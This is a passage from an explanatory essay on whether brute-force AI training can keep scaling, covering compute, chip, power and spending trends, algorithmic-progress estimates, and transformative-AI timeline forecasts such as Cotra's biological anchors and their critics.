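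This problem is worst on difficult tasks, where brute force should be most useful. Suppose a checker passes every correct attempt, but also passes one in 100 wrong attempts. If the model solves half the problems, 99% of the attempts that pass are correct. If it solves only one problem in 1,000, about 91% of the attempts that pass are wrong, so training mostly reinforces wrong answers. More compute produces more passes of both kinds. Ding and Wang argue on similar grounds that an imperfect checker limits how far a system can improve, however much it practises.

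The best use of scarce real experience may therefore be to correct the simulator. Suppose simulators can supply 99% of the 10,000 years of practice and real robots supply the other 1%. The simulators would finish their share in about 36 days, and 100 robots would finish theirs in one year, instead of the century they would need to supply all of it. Nobody knows whether 1% would be enough, and the share needed is probably different for handling metal brackets than for handling wet clothes. A developer could test this for laundry by having a model practise loading a washing machine for thousands of simulated years, then for a year on 100 real robots.

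## How far chips, power and money can carry the method

Simulating thousands of years of laundry takes a lot of chips and electricity, so the brute-force approach depends on how quickly developers can get more of both. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was four- to fivefold a year.

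The newer figure is a better guide to the years up to 2025 than to 2026, because companies disclose little about their latest models. In mid-2026 the largest training run of known size was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That run took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI.

### Where the growth comes from

A developer can increase training compute by using faster chips, using more of them, or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated how quickly each of these grew from 2018 onwards:

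| Component | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× |
| Total training compute | 4.17× |

The first three rows multiply to only 3.6 because some models in the data lack one or more of these details. In proportional terms, more chips accounted for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third, and faster chips for the rest.

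Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who waits can start with better technology. Suppose that chips and algorithms together make training *g* times more efficient each year, and the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run that starts *T* years before that date gets *T* years of training, but on technology that is *g*ᵀ times less efficient than the technology available at the end. The useful total is proportional to

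*T* / *g*ᵀ,

which is largest when *T* = 1/ln *g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. That makes *g* about 4, and the longest worthwhile run about 8.6 months. On the recent trend, runs will reach that length around 2027.

If runs then stop lengthening, fivefold growth falls to about 3.6-fold. In a 2025 podcast, Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman discussed a lower figure of 2.5- to threefold. Edelman suspected that growth had already dropped below fivefold, partly because companies don't want to wait six months to start turning a model into a product. Both still expected a run of 10²⁹ operations by 2030, 200 times the size of Grok 4's.

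Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. The cost of training a frontier model has risen 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The product of these rates is about 5.2, close to the yearly growth in compute. With a fixed budget, a developer would have needed almost six years of chip improvements to increase compute tenfold.

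The leading developers have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the total and both growth rates held, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow little faster than the world's total. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

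### What specialised chips gain and give up

Graphics processors, or GPUs, can do thousands of simple calculations at once, for many kinds of program. Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs, are more specialised. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a TPU does this with a block of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. It therefore fetches each number from memory less often and needs less control circuitry.

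At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100, a common GPU from the previous generation, according to Epoch AI. The multiple was 4.4 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 2.3 for Nvidia's newer GB300. But the comparison uses Nvidia's selling price, which includes a large profit, while for Google's and Amazon's chips it uses what the companies pay to have them made. Part of the TPU's advantage is therefore that Google doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. The comparison also uses the speeds on the specification sheets, and real programs run slower.

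TPUs are becoming a large part of the supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of two million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

In return, TPUs give up flexibility. They work best when a programmer can arrange the calculation into large, regular blocks in advance, and they work poorly when a program often chooses between different steps or jumps around in memory. This could matter if Sutton is right about how machines should learn. A system that changes a few weights after each experience does small, irregular calculations, and chips designed for today's large batches might run it poorly.

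Simulators often have the same problem. Each copy of a game like Dota is in a different situation, so each has to apply different rules at any given moment. Each copy also has to finish computing one moment before it can start the next. OpenAI ran its copies of Dota on ordinary processors and used GPUs for the neural network.

How much a specialised chip helps depends on how much of each attempt is spent running the network. If running the game takes 80% of the time and running the network takes 20%, a chip that runs the network ten times faster shortens the attempt by only 18%. In Go, the rules are so simple that running the network takes nearly all the time. If applying the rules takes 1% of the time, the same chip makes each attempt about nine times faster. This helps explain why DeepMind could use thousands of TPUs to generate AlphaZero's games.

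Programmers can sometimes rewrite a physics simulator so that a GPU simulates thousands of robots in parallel. World models don't need this rewriting because they are neural networks, which already run well on GPUs.

A language model spends much of its practice time writing. It must read its weights from memory for every new token, so faster memory can help more than faster arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity for language models to practise may therefore be growing faster than the usual compute figures suggest.

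### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Cheaper practice is of limited use if each improvement takes vastly more of it. In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that this is true of language models. He compared two ways of using extra compute on a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. A developer can train the model with more reinforcement learning, or let it think for longer each time someone uses it.

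Ord's estimate goes as follows:

1. OpenAI published two charts for o1, its first reasoning model. They plot its accuracy on a mathematics competition against compute, on a scale where each equal step is a tenfold increase.
2. Thinking about 100 times longer raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. About 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%.
3. The second line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart, which covers o1 and its successor o3, fits this: a 10,000-fold increase took accuracy from about 26% to 88%.
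4. In general, *k* times more reinforcement learning has the same effect as √*k* times more thinking. Ten times more training is worth about three times more thinking.
5. Other researchers had estimated that 100 times more pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, is worth 1,000 times more thinking. Matching it with reinforcement learning would therefore take 1,000², or a million, times more.

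The early gains were cheap because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total bill by about 9%, but once it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase raises the bill 5.5-fold. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal spending on the two by July 2025. Ord calculated that another millionfold increase would require replacing every GPU that trained Grok 4 with five new data centres, and would use as much electricity as the world does in five years.

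He therefore expected one more cheap tenfold increase, after which progress would slow and developers would have to rely increasingly on longer thinking. He believed longer thinking had already produced most of the gains, because reinforcement learning had mainly taught models to make good use of chains of thought around 30 times longer.

This is a serious problem for the brute-force view, which assumes that a developer pays for training once and then copies the result for almost nothing. A customer who needs 100 times more thinking has to pay for it each time they ask a question.

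### Replies to Ord

The millionfold figure is uncertain because the calculation squares a very rough number. If a pretraining step is worth 300 times more thinking instead of 1,000, the figure falls from a million to 90,000. The slopes also come mostly from OpenAI's charts of one competition, and the company had removed the numbers from the compute axes.

Ord explained the shallow slope by pointing out that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for each operation. One critic replied that if reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less informative than pretraining, the whole curve would shift sideways but stay just as steep. The curve would flatten only if training became less informative as it went on.

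Longer attempts could have this effect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If the length of an attempt rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of that number. A hundred times more compute then allows only ten times more steps, which is enough to halve the slope. Ord agreed that this was probably part of the explanation.

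It also suggests remedies for developers, such as limiting the length of attempts or buying more varied practice tasks so that the model doesn't overfit to the ones it has. The critic guessed that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, which is still inefficient, but much less so than Ord's figure implies.

Another objection was that extra thinking can't fully replace training. An older model eventually stops benefiting from more time, while a better-trained one can use that time to solve harder problems. Ord agreed that training makes longer thinking useful, and said his concern was who would pay for the thinking. A $20 monthly subscription costs less than a dollar a day. At constant prices, 1,000 times more thinking would cost hundreds of dollars a day, which few people could afford. Companies might pay that much for harder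 and more valuable work.

However, the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, something that costs 1,000 times too much becomes affordable in three to four years. But this probably overstates how fast the best models are getting cheaper to run, because part of the fall comes from small models matching what only large ones could do before.

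Progress hadn't slowed a year after Ord's essay. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. GPT-6 Astra's 96.7% on the adapted setup of ARC-AGI-3 is hard to attribute mainly to longer thinking, since the model got that score at its lowest reasoning setting.

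These results count against a sharp slowdown by late 2026, but they don't settle how well reinforcement learning scales, because newer models may also have had more pretraining and better data. Pretraining doesn't always increase, though, and GPT-5 had less of it than its predecessor, according to the news site Transformer. A developer could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by giving copies of one pretrained model different amounts of it, then comparing them on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks with the same limit on thinking.

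### Better algorithms that need more compute

Better algorithms could compensate for slower growth in compute, but their benefits may depend on compute too. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic improvements between 2012 and 2023 reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of language modelling performance by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which improvements were responsible.

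Researchers took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. They also compared it with an LSTM, the leading language network before the transformer. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can look back at earlier words directly. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but the actual combined saving was only 7.9-fold because some of the improvements overlapped.

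The researchers then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. To reach a fairly easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, gives this breakdown:

| Change | Estimated saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
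| Better balance between model size and data (the Chinchilla law) | 3.7× |
| Other improvements | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,400× |

The first two changes help more at larger scales, and they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The extrapolation is long, however, because the networks had fewer than 30 million parameters. Researchers have also had much more practice tuning large transformers than large LSTMs. The total falls short of the estimate of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better data and other untested changes might account for the difference.

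This makes it hard to divide the credit between compute and algorithms. A developer in 2023 who still used LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times more compute, but a transformer would have helped a developer with a tiny budget much less. The large saving depended on both the algorithm and the amount of compute.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers invented nothing new and just trained larger transformers every year, their efficiency would still appear to rise by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM. It wouldn't rise at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Forecasters who add growth in compute to past algorithmic progress may therefore count some of the effect of compute twice.

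If this is right, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well. It could also make good ideas harder to recognise. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, tested several techniques on a small version of GPT-2. Three that work at any scale together reduced the computing power needed 3.5-fold, while he estimates the transformer's benefit at large scale to be 10- to 50-fold. Multi-query attention, a later technique that reduces the memory a model needs, seemed unimportant when researchers tried it on small models in 2019 but became valuable once models had grown.

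This is a problem for the software intelligence explosion that Forethought expects, because the automated researchers might not have enough compute to find an advance comparable to the transformer. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s. The LSTM comparison partly supports Davidson, because it revealed the transformer's advantage using tiny networks, although the researchers already knew which design to test.

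### Byrnes's account of algorithmic progress

Byrnes thinks the core learning algorithm has improved surprisingly little. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he sets aside the transformer and the Chinchilla correction and estimates that everything else has improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had put current progress at about fourfold a year, which would amount to about 16,000-fold over seven years.

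Byrnes suspects that such high figures include other kinds of progress. Better training data can make a model much more useful without changing how it learns. Reinforcement learning and methods for handling long inputs let models do new things, and new abilities are hard to express as a saving in compute. Engineers also make programs run faster on particular chips, but these gains are limited because a program can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

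Engineering gains are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, has trouble connecting them, and drops to 40%. Its engineers then get back to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times more efficient, but an estimate that assumed the new chips would run at 60% already includes that gain.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that the drop could combine a 6-fold saving from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. He chose these figures to fit the total, so the breakdown shows only that his account is possible. He also says he has no experience of training language models.

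His estimate would make longer runs worthwhile. If algorithms improve by 30% a year instead of threefold, the same formula gives a maximum of about 21 months instead of 8.6. Developers could then keep lengthening their runs for some years after 2027, though few might want to wait that long for a product.

Byrnes's low estimate covers only language models as they are, so it is little evidence about the different algorithm he expects someone to find.

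### Electricity, memory and borrowing

Each further improvement in a language model takes more compute than the last. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, starts from a simplified scaling law:

*L* − *E* ∝ *C*^(−*κ*)

As in the Chinchilla law, *L* is the loss and *E* is the part that always remains. *C* is compute, and *κ* measures how quickly compute reduces the rest. To halve the part that training can reduce, a developer needs 2^(1/*κ*) times as much compute. The original Chinchilla figures give a *κ* of about 0.154, which means 90 times as much compute. Lu's illustrative value of 0.063 means about 60,000 times as much. Lu concludes that chips, algorithms and engineering must keep becoming more efficient, or the cost and energy needed for progress will become impractical. However, even a small reduction in loss may bring a valuable new skill.

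Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in July 2026 that AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. The capacity of the data centres OpenAI uses grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most of the large sites that will open by late 2028 should already be under construction.

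The largest single sites may also grow more slowly. Their record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. On the same trend, the record would reach about 6 million in January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion site is due to have 3.7 million by then. A company that can't get enough power in one place can spread a training run over several sites, though it then has to move a lot of data between them.

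An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory, which manufacturers attach right beside the processor in a difficult step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI found that memory and packaging, not processors, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. The memory shortage is a particular problem for reinforcement learning on long tasks, because a model has to keep a working record of everything it has read and written in the chip's memory.

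Money may run short before chips or power do. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If that happens, they will have to fund any further increase from savings, borrowing or new shareholders. The companies that use the chips are also spending much more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

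Total spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, this spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to grow fourfold a year. If chips' performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of the world's current output. Investors could hardly provide that much unless AI had already made the economy grow far faster.

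If spending levelled off instead, the same budget would still buy about 1.5 times as much new computing power each year as the year before. Developers could keep adding chips and training larger models, but growth would be far slower than the fivefold growth of the early 2020s.

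## What follows for forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

Slower growth in compute would delay transformative AI only if compute is what developers are short of. The best-known forecast assumes that it is. In the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model and when a developer could afford it. She used "transformative model" to mean a single system whose many copies would amount to transformative AI.

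### The parts of Cotra's forecast

The forecast combines four estimates:

1. Training the model with the algorithms of 2020 takes some number of operations, which Cotra works out by comparison with the brain.
2. Better algorithms halve that number every two to three years.
3. The price of compute halves about every two and a half years.
4. The most that anyone will spend on one training run reaches $1 billion in 2025. It then doubles every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP.

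After 2025, the last three multiply to about 2.5, so each year a developer can afford a model that would have cost about 2.5 times its budget the year before. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer can afford the compute required.

The compute required is much the least certain of the four. Cotra made six estimates of it, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives their medians:

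| Anchor | What it assumes training is like | Operations needed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
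| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that waits up to 32 years for feedback | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | All the activity of nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

She gave the three brain-sized networks 65% of the weight between them, the genome and evolution 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. This gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

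### Where sample efficiency enters

For the brain-sized networks, the compute required is

*F* × *H* × *K* × *P*ᵃ.

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per *subjective second*, the time it takes the model to process as much data as a person does in a second. For text, a subjective second covers three or four words. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* × *P*ᵃ is the number of training examples the model needs. *H* is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in each example.

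With typical values from the report, *F* is 10¹⁶ and the model needs about 10¹³ examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes about 10²⁹ operations and 320,000 years of experience, about 10,000 times as much as a 32-year-old has had. Cotra's forecast therefore already assumes that the model needs far more data than a person does, and that developers make up for this with compute.

If each training example lasts a year instead of a second, the model needs ten trillion years of experience and about 32 million times as much compute. With affordable compute growing 2.5-fold a year, that delays the forecast by about 19 years.

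Only the lifetime anchor assumes that machines learn roughly as efficiently as people. Its median estimate of the training compute required is three million times lower than the medium-horizon anchor's. Cotra gave it little weight, partly because it implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's would already produce transformative AI. Byrnes would put the requirement even lower, but only for an algorithm that nobody has found.

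A model may not need long training examples to learn to do long tasks. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which gives almost immediate feedback, yet they can now do programming work that takes people hours. If skills keep transferring from short examples to long tasks, *H* can stay small. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think short-horizon training might be enough. She had also lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, and progress had surprised her.

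The formula leaves out two costs that matter for brute-force experience. Cotra added nothing for the compute needed to run the environment in which a model practises, according to a passage of the report quoted in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. She also assumed that acquiring the data would cost little, which fits office work poorly because developers pay experts to write the tasks.

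Kokotajlo defended the framework in a comment on Cotra's post *Draft report on AI timelines*. He pointed out that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the initial requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. This works in principle, but unlike with chip prices, there is no long record of how quickly developers collect data on, say, hospital sales.

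### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), argued that forecasts of this kind don't work at all. One of his examples is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match that by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive around then.

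Yudkowsky thinks the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know, and how much computing power AGI takes at that level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot on a graph. He expects the first AGI to use computation very differently from a brain, and if it does, the number of operations in a brain, or in a brain-sized network, is irrelevant to the date. Similarly, he argues, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because computers use energy very differently from brains.

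Yudkowsky also tested the assumption of steady algorithmic progress against the past. If algorithms had halved the compute required every two to three years, they would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. A programmer with 50 times the compute but only the methods of 2006 should have been able to reproduce anything AI could do in 2021, which Yudkowsky found absurd. The switch from LSTMs to transformers partly supports him, since that change alone cut the compute required by an estimated factor of 352 at the scale of 2023.

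The usual reply is that Cotra's date is a soft upper limit. Training one enormous model is an unusually wasteful way to build transformative AI, so by the time a developer can afford it, somebody will probably have built transformative AI that way or by a cheaper method. On this view, a new method can only make the date earlier.

Yudkowsky answered that this holds only if brute force works. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. So the dispute about the forecast depends on whether brute force works. If it does, a better way of learning can make transformative AI arrive earlier but isn't necessary. If it doesn't, no amount of compute is enough, and Cotra's method can't give a date.

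### How the report's numbers have fared

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's forecast with what had happened by early 2026 and found it fairly accurate about chip prices and spending. She had not accounted for training runs getting longer, but her largest error was about algorithms. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimates 3 times. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute, Epoch's estimate means that *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, grew 10.7-fold a year.

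According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected 3.6-fold growth, but her assumptions give 2.5-fold growth after 2025. Both figures are far too low.

Her estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly, as they could for a standard image test. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

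Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in 2023 to allow for AI that speeds up AI research, and got a median of 2043. When John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model, the date moved to around 2030. Faster growth rates alone moved it only to late 2034. The rest came from cutting the estimate of the compute required for full automation about 5,000-fold, which relied on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks.

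If algorithms improved threefold a year from mid-2020 to mid-2025, the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that trained Grok 4 were equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times Cotra's lifetime anchor but only 1/800 of the short-horizon anchor. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs will reach the short-horizon median in 2028, the medium one in 2030 and the long one in 2033. At 2.5-fold a year, the dates are 2032, 2039 and 2045. The choice between these growth rates therefore shifts the dates about as much as the 100,000-fold gap between the short- and long-horizon requirements.

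Astral Codex Ten considers the short-horizon anchor already ruled out, because AI can do most tasks that take people seconds and still isn't AGI. This seems to confuse the length of a task with the length of a training example. By the figures above, no known training run had reached the short-horizon median by mid-2025, so it was too early to rule the anchor out.

Astral Codex Ten also finds that the change of method Yudkowsky expected hasn't happened. The models of 2026 are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and they can do far more than GPT-4. Reasoning models sped up progress in 2024, but they weren't a big enough change to count, according to Astral Codex Ten. Someone could reasonably disagree, since Yudkowsky doubted the GPT design and methods of 2021, and developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning. He was right, though, that 2050 was probably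 too late.

### What a better way of learning is worth in years

Suppose the compute that developers can use grows *g*-fold a year, and someone finds a method that cuts the compute required *k*-fold. The date at which developers have enough compute then moves forward by

log *k* / log *g* years.

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, close to its recent rate, a 100-fold saving is worth about 3 years and a million-fold saving about 9. The value rises steeply if growth slows:

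| Saving in compute | *g* = 10.7 | *g* = 4.5 | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 5 years | 11 years |
| 1 million-fold | 5.8 years | 9.2 years | 15 years | 34 years |
| 32 million-fold | 7.3 years | 11.5 years | 19 years | 43 years |

The last row shows the saving from training on examples that last a second instead of a year. The last column roughly shows the case where spending on chips stops growing and only their performance per dollar improves. Developers who wait a few years get most of what a better algorithm would have given them if growth is fast, but finding that algorithm could matter more than anything else they do if their budget is fixed.

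The formula assumes that growth is steady, that compute is the only thing missing, that the saving doesn't shrink at large scale, and that the growth rate doesn't already include the new method. The 10.7-fold figure includes algorithmic progress, so adding a new algorithm on top of it may count the same improvement twice.

An improvement can also reduce the experience a system needs by much more than it reduces compute. If a system needs 100 times less data but does 30 times more calculation on each piece, its compute falls only 3.3-fold, which is equivalent to about ten months of compute growth at 4.5-fold a year. Knoche expects this kind of improvement. It would help more in a job where real experience is slow to collect.

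A more efficient method can't bring transformative AI forward to a date before the method is discovered. Suppose brute force would be enough in 2035, and a method that cut the compute needed by a factor of a million would have made the same system affordable in 2026. If researchers find that method in 2032, they gain three years instead of nine. If Byrnes is right that existing chips are already enough, the forecast depends almost entirely on when someone makes the discovery, and trends in compute are little help in predicting that.

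### How Irpan changed his mind

In August 2020, Irpan gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. In 2024 he changed the forecast to 10% by 2028 and 25% by 2035, and kept the 50% and 90% dates the same. Between the two forecasts, his estimate of compute's share of progress rose from 65% to about 80%.

This change affected only the early dates because Irpan expected AGI to take a long time if scaling stops working and not very long if it keeps working. His growing confidence in scaling made an early date more likely, but scaling could still stop working, so a late date remained quite possible.

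In 2020 he also tried to describe the most believable route to early AGI. Someone would build a useful app on a large language model, customers would pay for it, and the money would buy the hardware for a larger model. He thought too many things had to go right for this to happen, but most of them did go right after ChatGPT came out.

By 2024, Irpan thought data was a harder problem than chips. OpenAI had hoped that self-play would turn compute into data, but he recalled that self-play usually worked only in game-like environments with at most a few hundred objects or characters.

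He expected language models to get round this by producing data good enough to train on. Progress would then depend mainly on how much compute developers had. His early dates therefore rely more on brute-force experience spreading beyond games than on a new way of learning. Brute-force experience has since spread mainly to mathematics and programming.

### If compute grows more slowly

A 2025 study looked at what slower growth in compute would do to a different measure of progress. METR's *time horizon* is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue as follows:

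1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Ideas get harder to find as the algorithms improve.
3. If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, the efficiency of algorithms settles into growing at a rate proportional to it.
4. Compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The growth of the time horizon should therefore be proportional to the growth of compute.

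If compute growth slows from fourfold a year to twofold, for example, its growth rate on a logarithmic scale halves, and the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this argument on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models used much the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't regard this result as decisive.

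If growth in compute slows from about 2028, as OpenAI's own spending projections imply, AI systems are forecast to reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% success rate would come seven years later than it would without the slowdown. Harder milestones would be delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

The argument assumes that experiments limit algorithmic progress and researchers' labour doesn't. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for human researchers, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so the result hardly changed. But they assume that no software intelligence explosion happens. If millions of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips, as Forethought hopes, the delay could be much shorter.

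Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 170 days, which puts one-month tasks at 80% reliability around 2029. It predicted that, at about that time, AI would start speeding up AI research substantially and growth in compute would start to slow. Progress could therefore accelerate or stall around 2030, depending on which effect is larger. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicted faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because AI had become more useful for AI research.

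### Erdil's case for a longer wait

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, and a 30% chance that it will happen within ten. Epoch AI published the essay, but Erdil noted that many of his colleagues there expected shorter timelines.

His first argument starts with an estimate that people who could work remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If Nvidia's revenue had kept growing exponentially, it would have reached that level in seven or eight years. But very fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

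Erdil also compares chips with brains. He estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so all human brains together perform about 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform only 4 × 10²¹. He expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the workers it replaces, because machines keep only a small advantage in speed and cost on the tasks that people do best. He calculates that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could buy ten times the computing power of all human brains.

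His case depends heavily on the growth rate. Nvidia's chips would need about 2,500 times more computing power to match the world's brains. If their computing power grows threefold a year, as the world's total AI computing power did in 2025, that takes about seven years, until around 2032. If it grows only 1.5-fold a year, as it would under a fixed budget, that takes about 19 years, close to Erdil's median.

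He also cites poor sample efficiency as a reason to expect AI to be expensive to run. This argument is less convincing, because inefficient learning raises the cost of training, which a developer can spread across millions of copies. It makes each copy expensive to run only if the copy has to keep learning on the job or think for a long time to make up for what it never learned.

Like Whitfill and colleagues, Erdil thinks AI research needs more compute for experiments as well as more researchers. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the following decade while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He expects explosive economic growth eventually, but only after AI has automated a large part of the economy and can help build more chips and power stations.

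### Forecasts from late 2026

Two founders of DeepMind gave much earlier dates. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In November, Digg reported that Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the ability to learn an unfamiliar skill from little experience. A large collection of separately trained skills wouldn't be enough. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The system couldn't practise on examples of the answer. His forecast therefore depends on AI getting much better at learning or at transferring what it knows, although larger models might achieve this without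 a new algorithm.

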